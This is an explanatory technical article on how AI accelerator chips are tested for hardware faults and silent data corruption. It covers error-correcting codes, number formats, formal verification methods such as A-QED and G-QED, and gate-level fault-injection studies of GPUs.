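# Testing AI chips for faults, device variability and adversarial inputs

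## How AI chips compute and how hardware faults change the result

An AI accelerator is a chip that mainly does the arithmetic of neural networks. The most widely used are graphics processing units (GPUs), which NVIDIA and AMD sell, and the chips that large cloud companies design for their own data centres, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

Like any chip, an accelerator can return a wrong result because of a design mistake, a manufacturing flaw in one copy, a worn-out circuit or a hit from a stray particle. The machine may then stop, or it may continue with a wrong number and give no error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption (SDC). Programmers typically assume that a chip will work correctly for its whole life, as Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, and large distributed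 systems are often designed on the assumption that any hardware error will cause an immediate crash. Their data from Google's machines contradict both assumptions.

Mathematical proof, simulation, deliberately introduced faults, particle beams, factory tests and data-centre records can all help show how far to trust an AI chip before it goes into service. What each method can reveal depends on how the chip computes and where in the chip a fault occurs.

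### From weights to outputs

A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, the activations, and multiplies each by a weight, a number that training has set. It then adds up the products:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

A layer has thousands of such outputs and usually handles many inputs at once, so computing them all means multiplying one matrix by another. Each output then goes through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the results become the next layer's activations. Matrix multiplications make up nearly all the computation. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, estimates that training a frontier model takes about 10^25 multiply-and-add operations.

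The TPU is a fairly simple example of this hardware. Weights and activations start out in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Ironwood, the 2025 TPU, has 192 gibibytes of HBM (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online book How To Scale Your Model, describes how the chip multiplies two matrices. The chip copies blocks of both matrices from HBM into a smaller, faster memory next to the arithmetic units. It then loads them piece by piece into the matrix-multiply unit, which multiplies 8 rows of activations at a time by a 128-by-128 square of weights, and copies the results back to HBM as they emerge.

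The matrix-multiply unit is a systolic array, a grid of identical cells that each have a multiplier and an adder. Recent TPUs have grids of 256 by 256, or 65,536 cells, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) lists only multipliers, adders and flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) in such an array. Each cell holds one weight. As an activation passes through, the cell multiplies it by the weight, adds the sum from the cell above and passes the new total down. Finished sums leave at the bottom without partial sums going to memory. A permanent fault in one cell can therefore affect every sum that passes down its column.

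The core also has a vector unit, which applies the functions between layers, and a scalar unit, which fetches instructions, works out memory addresses and starts data transfers. According to How To Scale Your Model, a single scalar core directs 2,048 vector arithmetic units and four matrix units. Using so little control circuitry for so much arithmetic is efficient, but it also means that a control fault can affect many calculations.

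A GPU arranges the same components differently. It has around a hundred processors, called streaming multiprocessors, each with its own scheduler, general arithmetic units and "tensor cores" for matrix multiplication. The processors share a hierarchy of caches between them and the HBM.

### From a fault to a wrong output

A fault is a flaw in the hardware. It produces an error when it makes a signal take the wrong value, and the error matters if it changes the program's output. Often a fault causes no error, or the error never reaches the output. The program may not be using the faulty circuit, or a wire stuck at 1 may be carrying a value that should be 1 anyway. If a product that should be −3 comes out as −5, the error disappears when the next step turns every negative number into zero. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a study of a small accelerator for satellites, simulated single faults in the circuit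 and found that most had no effect. Faults corrupted memory more often during dense convolutions, which use more of the arithmetic circuits.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group, sorts the results of a hardware fault into four outcomes, as described in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A benign or masked fault leaves the output unchanged. A corrected fault triggers a protection mechanism that repairs the value. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) triggers a detector, but the hardware cannot restore the right value. In silent data corruption (SDC), the output is wrong and no detector is triggered. In their own simulations at NVIDIA, Tung and colleagues add "hang", for a run that takes more than twice as long as the fault-free one.

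Hangs, crashes and DUEs delay work, but operators know about them. Jouppi remarks that failure is preferable to SDC, because a training job can restart from its last saved state only if somebody knows about the error.

These categories can overlap in practice, because a silent error can later cause a crash. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) traces one crash at ByteDance to a remainder operation that silently returned a wrong index. The program failed a few lines later, when it used the index to read outside a table, and the error message pointed to code that was correct. The fault counts as an SDC if the output is taken to be the result of the remainder operation, and as a crash if it is taken to be the result of the whole program. Similarly, a corrupted layer whose error never changes the model's final answer counts as an SDC only if the output is measured at the layer. Two studies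 may therefore report different SDC rates because they measured the output at different points in the computation.

### What error-correcting codes protect

Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect memory well against wrong bits. When the memory stores a word, a circuit computes a few check bits from it, then recomputes and compares them when the word is read. In the usual version, a single wrong bit produces a mismatch that identifies the bit, and the hardware flips it back. Adept, an AI company that ran into hardware errors in its own training, explains that with two wrong bits the circuit can detect the error but not locate it, so the program halts. Engineers call this scheme SECDED, for "single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting". NVIDIA's documentation describes such correction on its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, along with measures that keep an uncorrectable memory error from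 harming other applications.

SECDED is not guaranteed to detect three or more wrong bits in a word. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a 2022 NVIDIA study, proposed stronger codes that reduce the risk of SDC by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED.

The larger gap in protection is outside memory. ECC checks that the word read from memory matches the word written, but a multiplier produces a new number, and nothing on the chip records what that number should be. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a particle can flip a bit of a running sum inside the multiply-and-add logic. No error-correcting code covers that logic, so the chip writes the corrupted sum through its protected caches into its protected memory as valid data, and ECC then preserves the wrong number. Adept's engineers saw this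 pattern, with a wrong calculation and nothing unusual on the ECC counters. Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that ECC-protected memory was not the source of the SDCs they investigated.

Designers can protect logic too, but this takes extra area and energy. Building a block twice and comparing the two results more than doubles both, and correcting an error by majority vote requires a third copy. Schemes that predict the parity of a result add less, but can still add over 20%, according to Mitra and colleagues. Commercial chips therefore carry only scattered checks in their arithmetic units and on their internal buses. The protective circuits can also be faulty. In the satellite accelerator of *Safe-NEureka*, the failures that remained under full protection came from faults in the voting circuits and the ECC logic.

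Faults can occur in both arithmetic units and control logic, but their effects differ. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, detectors often caught control faults, but those they missed could corrupt a large part of a processor's output, in many cases by leaving zeros instead of results. A fault in an arithmetic unit typically damaged fewer values, but arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area and so offer the most places for a fault to occur.

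### How much one wrong bit matters

The harm from a flipped bit depends on the number format. Accelerators save space and energy with short formats, and one of the commonest is bfloat16, which grew out of a software habit at Google. As Jouppi recounts, programs there stored 32-bit numbers by keeping only the top 16 bits. What remains is 1 sign bit *s*, 8 exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and 7 fraction bits that form a whole number *F*. For ordinary values the number is

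$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{128}\right)$$

The value 0.5 has *s* = 0, *E* = 126 and *F* = 0. Flipping one bit of it gives very different results:

| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.50390625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
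| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The smallest change, to 0.50390625, is a single step of the format and no worse than ordinary rounding. The largest, to 1.7 × 10^38, dominates any sum that includes it. That is still a valid bfloat16 number, so a check that looks only for infinities and "not a number" (NaN, the code for an undefined result) would miss it until a later operation overflowed. The same flip in the value 1 would give infinity immediately. The check would never detect a change to 0.75 or −0.5.

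The effect of a fault also depends on where in the calculation it occurs. TPUs multiply in bfloat16 but add in a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits. Converting a finished sum back to bfloat16 rounds away the lowest 16 of those bits, along with most errors in them. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that later additions can mask a fault in a running sum even before this conversion. Tung and colleagues found that faults in GPU logic changed several bits of a value more often than a single bit, and reached fraction bits more often than exponent bits. The table shows the range of possible harm but gives little indication of how likely each row is.

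### Where faults come from

A design bug is a mistake in the plan of the circuit, so every copy of the chip has it. Comparing two chips of the same model will not expose it, because both make the same error.

Manufacturing defects belong to individual chips. Mitra and colleagues separate defects that cause errors from the first day from early-life failures, where a chip starts out sound enough to pass its tests and degrades in use well before its expected end of life. Both kinds are permanent, but many are also intermittent: the flaw is always there and shows itself only at certain voltages, clock frequencies or temperatures. It may also need particular data. Engineers at Meta point out that nobody can try every possible combination of input values. (They use "transient" for load-dependent faults of this kind, a word that much of the research literature keeps for one-off events.)

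Wear is harder to tell apart from early-life failure. Zheng and colleagues found that 40% of ByteDance's confirmed cases surfaced around a year after deployment. They attribute this to cumulative degradation, citing a vendor's analysis that heavy use slowly shifts the resistance of the circuits. Google's researchers would probably call some of the same chips early-life failures and look for a manufacturing cause. ByteDance characterised only 23 GPUs, and the date of a chip's first error doesn't show whether it had a hidden weakness from the start. Heat speeds up wear, roughly doubling its rate for every 10 to 15 °C increase, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

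Radiation causes transient faults. A particle, often one that cosmic rays have produced in the atmosphere, deposits charge in the circuit and changes a bit without damaging the chip. Repeating the calculation normally gives the right answer, unlike when the chip has a defect.

Chips that compute with analogue memory store each weight as an electrical property of a tiny device. Nominally identical devices differ from one another and drift over time, so some inaccuracy is normal in these chips. Attackers may also cause errors, either by disturbing the hardware to create a fault or by supplying an adversarial input, which is altered so that even a fault-free chip computes a wrong answer.

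### Counting failures and defects

Engineers measure the rate of random failures in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion device-hours. If a chip has a rate of 100 FIT, a cluster of 10,000 such chips running for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, accumulates 10 million device-hours, and the expected number of failures is 100 × 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1.

Defective parts per million (DPM) counts chips instead of events. Mitra and colleagues estimate that 0.5% of chips, or 5,000 DPM, are replaced because of defects that factory tests missed. At that rate, the same cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about 50 defective ones.

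FIT suits radiation faults, since radiation may strike any chip. It can mislead for defects, because a few chips produce nearly all the errors and keep producing them. Google's known defective accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong results per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. This figure uses the same unit as FIT but covers only defective chips, and an average over the whole fleet would hide them among the healthy ones.

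### When a chip can be tested

The opportunities come in a fixed order, and the first four fall before the chip does any real work.

1. Before manufacture, engineers check the design itself, by proof or simulation. They work on a register-transfer-level (RTL) description, which specifies registers and the operations between them, and on a gate-level one, which lists the individual logic gates.
2. When the first chips come back from the factory, engineers compare their behaviour with the design over a range of operating conditions. Beam tests need real silicon too, so they can begin only here.
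3. During production the manufacturer tests every chip. Scan tests shift patterns of bits through the chip's own storage cells, system-level tests run actual programs, and burn-in applies raised voltage and temperature to bring out weak parts. Mitra and colleagues report that manufacturers often regard more than several minutes per chip as impractical.
4. After assembly into servers, and again after installation in the data centre, the operator can run tests that last for hours. Ironwood has a self-test engine inside its matrix unit, which Jouppi and colleagues say runs both in the factory and during data-centre burn-in, to catch chips that have passed the structural tests.
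5. In service, tests can use idle moments or wait until a machine is out for repair. Google's TPU 8t checks its own units during idle cycles, ServeTheHome reports.
6. After an operator has removed a suspect chip, the manufacturer can try to reproduce the error and find its cause. A successful diagnosis can lead to a new factory test for the same kind of defect.

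## Checking a chip's design before it is made

Fixing a design bug in a finished chip may mean making the chip again, so engineers look for bugs while the design is still code, usually written at register-transfer level (RTL). They can simulate the design by running it in software on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. They can also use formal verification to prove that the design has a certain property for every permitted input, or at least for every run up to a certain length.

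Verifying a chip's design takes more people than creating it. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 industry study in which chip projects had an average peak of over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers. The designers also spent about half their time on verification.

### Simulation and coverage

A simulation needs a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and checks its outputs. The correct outputs usually come from a reference model, a simpler program that computes the same function without imitating the hardware. The reference model can be much shorter than the design. For the multiply-and-add unit of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source AI accelerator, *QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 35,320 lines of code in the design and 561 in the reference model.

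Engineers write some tests by hand, for cases that worry them, and use a program to generate many more at random within the rules for valid inputs. They then measure coverage to see what the tests have exercised. Code coverage records which lines and branches of the design have run. For functional coverage, engineers list the situations they want to see, such as a buffer filling up, and record which have occurred. They keep adding tests until both measures reach a target, often 100%.

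A design with full coverage can still contain many bugs. Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, restates an old point in the trade, that coverage shows the simulation reached a state but not that the data were correct on the way there. A line of code that adds two numbers counts as covered after a single addition, and the list of situations to cover includes only those that somebody thought of.

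### Too many inputs to try

Only the smallest circuits can be tested on every possible input. Two 32-bit operands can form 2^64 pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion pairs per second, testing them all would take about 585 years, and a simulator is far slower than that. Two numbers in bfloat16, a short format used in AI chips, form only 2^32 pairs, or 4.3 billion, but the circuit also adds their product to a 32-bit running sum, which brings the number of possible inputs back to 2^64.

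Internal state multiplies this again, because every one-bit storage cell doubles the number of states the circuit could be in. *A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators* (Singh, Lonsing and colleagues, 2020) describes a memory controller with about 17,000 such cells, which gives it about 2^17,000 conceivable states, a number with more than 5,000 digits. Many of these states can never occur, but nobody has a list of the possible ones.

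Simulation can therefore test only a sample of cases. The best-known bug it missed is the one in Intel's Pentium processor, which was found in 1994 to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. The chip's divider used a lookup table. Ken Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which traces the circuit in the silicon, attributes the bug to a mathematical mistake that left 16 entries out of the table. Five of the missing entries could cause errors. These held 0 instead of 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*.

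According to Cao and colleagues, about one in nine billion random operand pairs triggered the bug. A million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding it, and it would have taken about 27 billion tests to have a 95% chance. Intel said a user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM said once in 24 days and stopped selling Pentiums. Their estimates differed because they made very different assumptions about what people calculate and how often. Intel eventually agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

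### Bounded model checking

Formal tools don't try inputs one at a time. They treat the inputs as unknowns in a formula and look for values that would cause a failure. Bounded model checking does this for runs of limited length:

1. A tool translates the RTL into a logical formula *T*(*s*, *x*, *s′*). The formula is true when a chip in state *s* that receives input *x* moves to state *s′* at the next clock tick.
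2. Engineers write a property *P* that should hold in every state, for example that a full buffer never accepts another entry.
3. The tool chains together *k* copies of *T*, one for each clock cycle, starting from a permitted initial state and leaving all the inputs open.
4. It adds the condition that *P* fails in at least one cycle.
5. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether any choice of 0s and 1s makes a formula true, searches for a solution.

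If *I* is true only of permitted initial states, the whole formula is

$$I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0,x_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1},x_{k-1},s_k) \wedge \big(\neg P(s_0) \vee \dots \vee \neg P(s_k)\big)$$

A solution gives inputs that trigger a bug, and engineers can replay them in simulation. If there is no solution, the property holds for every run of up to *k* cycles, and the tool repeats the check with a larger *k*. Because the tool checks short runs first, the first failure it finds is also the shortest, which makes debugging easier.

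A bounded check misses a bug that takes even one cycle more than the bound to appear. One remedy is to start the check from a state other than reset. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (2019) gives the example of a hidden malfunction that depends on a 128-bit counter. No tool could follow the counter up from zero, but if the check starts with the counter at 2^128 − 1, a test of a few instructions exposes the problem. Another remedy is induction, in which the tool tries to prove that if the property has held for *k* consecutive cycles, it must hold in the next one. If the proof succeeds, it and the bounded check together cover runs of any length. The proof often fails even for a correct design, because the *k* cycles may begin in a state the real chip can never reach. Someone then has to find extra conditions that rule such states out.

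### Checking an accelerator against itself

Someone also has to write the properties. This is harder for accelerators than for ordinary processors, which have a detailed instruction manual to check against. Intel engineers Bhensdadiya, Patel and Jain point out in *Formal Verification Framework for Hardware Accelerator Designs* that accelerators often lack a precise specification and come in many configurations.

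Singh and colleagues' method, A-QED (Accelerator Quick Error Detection), needs hardly any specification. It checks that the same input always gives the same output, whatever came before it, which should hold for a large class of accelerators. In their example, an accelerator sends its inputs to four buffers in turn, but a wiring mistake keeps the pause signal from reaching the fourth. If the chip pauses on that buffer's turn, the buffer moves on and loses an input, and the chip returns the result for input 8 instead of the result for input 4. To find such bugs, A-QED temporarily adds a small module to the design. The module labels one input as the original and a later, identical one as the duplicate, and bounded model checking searches all sequences for a case where the two outputs differ.

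This check can't catch an input that gives the same wrong answer every time, so the Pentium's divider would have passed it. Singh and colleagues therefore define two more checks. One tests that every answer arrives within a time limit, and the other tests that each operation, run once from a fresh start, matches its specification. They prove that a design is fully correct if it passes all three checks and can always return to its initial state. They left the specification check out of their experiments because, they say, standard methods usually catch the bugs it would find.

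A-QED struggled with large designs. It had not finished checking NVDLA, which has about 16 million logic gates, when the 12-hour time limit expired. In *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021) split each design into smaller functional parts (89 for NVDLA) and check each part separately for consistency. They prove that any bug in the whole design will show up in the checks on the parts.

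The original method also excludes accelerators with settings that carry over from one operation to the next, such as a scale factor. Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues (2023), in *G-QED*, extend it to these by running three copies of the design:

- One copy works through a sequence of inputs until it is idle, and the tool records the settings it ends up with.
- Another receives the same sequence and then, with earlier work possibly still in progress, a pair of test operations. Typically one changes a setting and the other uses it.
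- The last copy works through any sequence that leaves the same settings, waits until it is idle, and then receives the same pair.

The last two copies must give the same answer. The method assumes that idle gaps between inputs don't affect results, and this was true of all the designs the team examined.

| Method | Designs | Bugs found | Effort, against the conventional process |
|---|---|---|---|
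| A-QED (2020) | Memory controller, 97,600 gates | All the known ones, plus 13% more | 1 person-day against 30 |
| A-QED with decomposition (2021) | 109 buggy versions of accelerators, up to 200 million gates | All that simulation had found | For NVDLA, 1 person-month against 9 |
| G-QED (2023) | Two industrial AI accelerators, 71,000 gates each (of 44 designs in all) | All the known ones, plus 9 more | 21 person-days against 370 |

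The G-QED result is the most informative because both accelerators had already passed their final checks, with 100% code and functional coverage from simulation and conventional formal verification combined. One of the nine remaining bugs appeared only after a particular sequence of 16 operations. The saving in effort is also plausible, since 250 of the 370 days had gone into building testbenches and writing properties, most of which G-QED doesn't need.

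The NVDLA figures are weaker evidence because the team estimated the conventional effort from the dates of the first and last changes in a public code repository. They also translated the design by hand into sequential C code, which removed its parallelism and pipelining and the bugs these can cause. G-QED works on designs of up to about half a million gates and runs of about 100 cycles, according to slides by Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues. That is enough for a block of an AI chip but far from enough for a whole chip.

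### Proving that arithmetic is correct

Equivalence checking can find the kind of mistake the Pentium had, which consistency checks miss. An equivalence checker searches for an input that makes two descriptions of a circuit produce different outputs. If no such input exists, the two are equivalent. Chip designers routinely use this to confirm that software has translated their RTL into logic gates correctly. For an arithmetic unit, they can also compare the RTL with a mathematical definition of the operation.

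Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) write that Intel has concentrated on such proofs ever since the Pentium bug. Its engineers mainly use symbolic simulation, in which a single run uses symbols that stand for whole sets of values. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that full formal verification of the execution engine, which does the calculations, was standard in virtually all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues write in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* that Intel made proof the main check on the Core i7's execution engine and dropped coverage-driven testing of it. *Chips with Confidence*, an Intel talk, mentions similar methods at AMD and IBM.

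Arithmetic circuits are hard to check automatically because the circuit and the reference model may compute the same answer in different ways. Cao and colleagues tried a commercial equivalence checker on the 32-bit floating-point units of an open-source processor and on NVDLA's 8-bit multiply-and-add unit. It proved the adder correct in 25 seconds, but had produced no result after 24 hours for multiplication, division, combined multiply-and-add or the NVDLA unit.

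### Verification with AI tools

Cao and colleagues then had AI agents, language models that can run software tools, write the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. For division, the circuit works out the quotient a few bits at a time over many cycles, while the reference model performs a single integer division. The agents linked the two with a pair of intermediate descriptions. One follows the circuit's procedure but uses ordinary whole numbers, and the other states the exact quotient and the rounding rule. Proving that each description is equivalent to the next proves that the circuit matches the reference model. The agents completed all four proofs that the commercial tool had failed to complete, in 7 to 30 hours each, and the longest has 170,923 lines. They also found a real bug in PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, where an instruction that should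 leave the registers unchanged could set one to zero.

The agents made mistakes, including four in their description of the floating-point rules, which a million random tests exposed. Such mistakes slow the work but can't get into a finished proof, because Lean would reject it. Lean can't check whether the RTL and the reference model were translated faithfully into Lean, so the team relied on comparisons with ordinary simulators for that. The method also handles only circuits with a single clock.

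In their survey, Zheng, Imperial and colleagues find that language models across the field propose properties, tests and repairs, and conventional tools check whether they are right. In Tran's *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026), for instance, a model repaired a bug in a small arithmetic unit and free software proved the result correct by induction. Models that judge correctness on their own do much worse, and one system in the survey could tell whether two circuits were equivalent only 68% of the time. Many of the survey's figures come from models of the GPT-4 generation and probably understate what current models can do.

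A harder problem is that the model may misunderstand what the chip is supposed to do. If it writes both the design and the tests from the same specification, it can misread a sentence the same way in both. *Spec2Cov* (2026), a system that writes tests to raise coverage, withholds the design code from the model at first, because a model that sees the code early may write tests that miss the code's bugs. In *From Language to Logic*, Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) have a model write properties and revise them for up to three rounds using feedback from a proof tool. This corrects wrong signal names and missing timing conditions. But if the design is wrong, revising a property until the tool can prove it may produce a property that treats the bug as correct behavior.

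Vedantam's agent raised functional coverage to 100% on three small designs, from as low as 67%, but the tests it wrote did not yet include an independent check of the data, so full coverage did not show that the designs were correct. In their own announcements, chip companies report more on speed. NVIDIA told reporters that in early tests its new processor ran verification software 1.5 times as fast as a rival's chip, according to Burt (2026), in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*.

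### What a proof leaves out

A proof compares a design with a specification, and the specification may be wrong. Specification errors caused four of the nine bugs that G-QED found. A specification may also be incomplete. For example, a proof that a buffer never overflows doesn't show that data leave it in the right order. For AI chips, even the right answer to a multiplication can depend on the designers' choices, because the matrix units don't follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) note in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that results differ between vendors and between generations of GPU. Engineers therefore have to decide how a matrix unit should round before they can prove that it rounds correctly.

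The proof also doesn't cover the physical chip. RTL treats every signal as a clean 0 or 1 that arrives before the next clock tick. In a real circuit, low voltage can make a signal arrive late, so designers need a separate timing analysis. The proof also doesn't rule out manufacturing defects or particle strikes, whose effects engineers study by simulating circuits with faults added. Finally, the compiler that turns the neural network into instructions for the chip can introduce errors even if the hardware is perfect. In *Application-Level Validation of Accelerator Designs Using a Formal Software/Hardware Interface*, Huang, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2023) address this problem by testing whole applications against a formal description of what the accelerator does.

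Defenders of formal verification reply that it removes classes of bug that sampling misses. The evidence supports them, at least for circuits small enough to prove correct. RTL simulation has nearly all the same blind spots as formal verification, and it also missed the Pentium bug and the nine bugs in the AI accelerators. Design bugs may also cause some of the failures that operators blame on defective chips. Mitra and colleagues give them as one possible reason manufacturers could find nothing wrong with 36% of the suspect chips that Google sent back for diagnosis.

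## Injecting faults into a simulated circuit

Engineers can study defects and particle strikes before any chip exists. They add a fault to a simulation of the circuit, run a program on it and see what happens to the result.

In an RTL simulation, faults usually go into the circuit's flip-flops, which store one bit each. A gate-level simulation runs more slowly but allows a fault on any wire in the netlist, the list of gates and their connections.

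### One injection, step by step

1. Engineers choose a fault model. To imitate a particle strike, they flip one stored bit at one moment. To imitate a permanent defect, they usually use a stuck-at fault, which holds one wire at 0 or at 1 for the whole run.
2. They run a program on the fault-free circuit and save its output. This is the golden run.
3. They choose a place for the fault, usually at random, and for a transient fault also a clock cycle.
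4. They run the same program again with the fault in place.
5. They compare the two outputs and record the fault as masked, as silent data corruption (SDC), as a detected unrecoverable error (DUE) or as a hang.
6. They repeat this with other faults until they can estimate how common each outcome is.

The number of injections needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the size of the circuit. Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, used 3,000 injections per experiment, which gives a margin of error of about 2.35 percentage points at 99% confidence. That is enough for common outcomes, but an outcome that follows one fault in a thousand would appear only about three times.

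Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, followed these steps with a small systolic array that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 32-bit registers. They chose simulation over a particle beam because it let them observe every register, while a beam test reveals little about the chip's internal signals. In a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, flipping a random bit in the registers that accumulate the final sums changed the network's answer up to about 25% of the time, while flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever did. A 32-bit register allows a much larger error, and the accumulators also hold their values for longer, which leaves more time for a fault to occur.

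Vulnerability depended on the program as much as on the circuit. When the same array ran LeNet, a small image-recognition network, the worst figure fell to about 2.5% for handwritten digits but rose to 30% for colour photographs. Even without faults, LeNet classified only 71% of the photographs correctly, against 99% of the digits. The team attributes the higher vulnerability to the network being less certain about the photographs, which leaves less margin for error. A vulnerability figure measured with one program may therefore not apply to the same chip running another.

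### NVIDIA's study of a data-centre GPU

Tung and colleagues injected faults into a gate-level simulation of a data-centre GPU. Their reduced model has two streaming multiprocessors, caches and the usual error-correcting codes. They wrote 63 small programs, each performing one operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, in one number format on a stream of test inputs. They then spread stuck-at faults evenly over the multiprocessors' logic, with about as many stuck at 0 as at 1, and simulated them one at a time.

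To save time, the team first discarded faults that a program's inputs could not reach. For one typical program, this cut the list from 6,925 candidates to 1,507. The simulations still took over three million simulator-hours, or more than 340 years on a single simulator. They produced about 25,000 SDC cases and 28,000 DUEs or hangs. Because the team had removed so many harmless faults, these counts don't measure the probability that a random defect will cause an SDC.

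The SDC cases contained about 600 million wrong values:

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Some other ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Plus or minus infinity | 0.62% |
| NaN | 0.39% |

Infinity and NaN are rare because every exponent bit has to be 1, so most values would need several bits to flip at once. The circuits that handle exponents are also simpler than those that handle fractions.

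Zeros are common because a control fault may cancel a calculation or send its result to the wrong address, and the output memory then keeps the zeros it held at the start. The share of zeros therefore depends partly on how the team set up the tests. In a real program, the memory might hold numbers from an earlier calculation, and the same fault would leave those in place.

Faults in two blocks of control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a multiprocessor's output. Faults in the first-level cache also corrupted many values at once, but the wrong values were mostly nonzero numbers that looked valid. Faults in tensor cores were more likely than faults in other units to produce NaN or infinity.

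Fewer than 40% of the wrong values that were ordinary nonzero numbers differed from the correct value in a single bit, whichever unit had the fault. A fault that flips only one bit can still make several bits of the result wrong, because arithmetic can spread the error. For example, if one bit of the 3 in 3 × 5 flips and makes it a 7, the product becomes 35 instead of 15, which changes three bits.

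The wrong values also formed regular patterns in memory. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, so the team divided each corrupted address by 32 and looked at the remainder. The errors repeated every 16 addresses when the faults were in the tensor cores, and every four when they were in the ordinary arithmetic units for 32-bit floating-point numbers. A likely reason is that one faulty circuit handles values at regular intervals.

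### What the patterns mean for checks and injectors

Training software often checks for NaN and infinity because the check takes little compute. Tung and colleagues conclude that such checks may catch only a small subset of SDCs. Their figure of 1.01% doesn't quite establish this, because it is a share of wrong values, not of faulty runs. The average SDC case had about 24,000 wrong values, and a single NaN among them would trigger the check. The check might therefore catch far more than 1% of cases, or less than 1% if a few faults produced nearly all the NaNs. It would miss every case in which the wrong values were all zeros or ordinary numbers. Checking for zeros wouldn't help much, because neural networks produce many zeros in normal operation.

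The results are a clearer problem for software fault injectors. Many of these tools flip one random bit in one random value, which imitates only a minority of the errors in NVIDIA's simulations and does not reproduce the regular spacing. Tung and colleagues propose that injectors instead select a faulty unit, then use the frequencies of the error patterns measured for that unit to determine which addresses to corrupt and whether each value becomes zero, infinity, NaN or another number.

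Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *LLM-PRISM*, and several of them worked on both studies. They injected stuck-at faults into RTL derived from NVIDIA's H100 GPU, with the number in each unit proportional to its area on the chip. The simulated units replayed calculations from real language-model training. The team collected over 6,000 "error signatures", records of which bits changed, by how much and in what pattern. A fault in a tensor core corrupted 3-by-3 patches of a matrix, always in the same bit. A fault at the output of a multiply-and-add unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a wildly wrong one. A fault in the first-level cache corrupted an entire row.

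When the team replayed these signatures in software, they gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns. This seems to conflict with Tung and colleagues' advice, but the two may be compatible, because single-bit flips could be more common than any one multi-bit pattern without accounting for most errors.

Single-bit flips seem to be much more common in ordinary processors (CPUs). Tung and colleagues cite a range of 72–98% for Alibaba's CPUs from *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The difference may be partly due to the two studies' methods. Wang and colleagues collected over ten thousand errors from real defective processors, 27 of which they examined closely, and some of their tests repeat one instruction in a loop. The GPU figures come from simulated faults, and in the matrix programs an error can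 spread to other bits through many additions. In both studies, flips mostly affect the fraction of a floating-point number.

### How closely simulated faults resemble real defects

A stuck-at fault is a crude model of a defect. A real defect may join two wires that should be separate, or make a signal arrive late only at certain voltages or temperatures. Tung and colleagues acknowledge more accurate models, but say that commercial simulators generally don't support them. They also argue that the choice of model matters little for their purpose, because an error at a given point in the circuit travels through the same gates to the output whatever its cause, and so should leave a similar pattern. They concede that some defects may produce wider patterns.

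This argument is plausible for the shape of the errors but weaker for their frequency. A stuck wire is wrong whenever it should carry the other value, while a slow wire can cause an error only when its signal changes, and often doesn't even then. The study doesn't compare its simulated errors with those from defective GPUs, which would test the argument. Many factory tests are also based on stuck-at faults, and some defective chips pass them.

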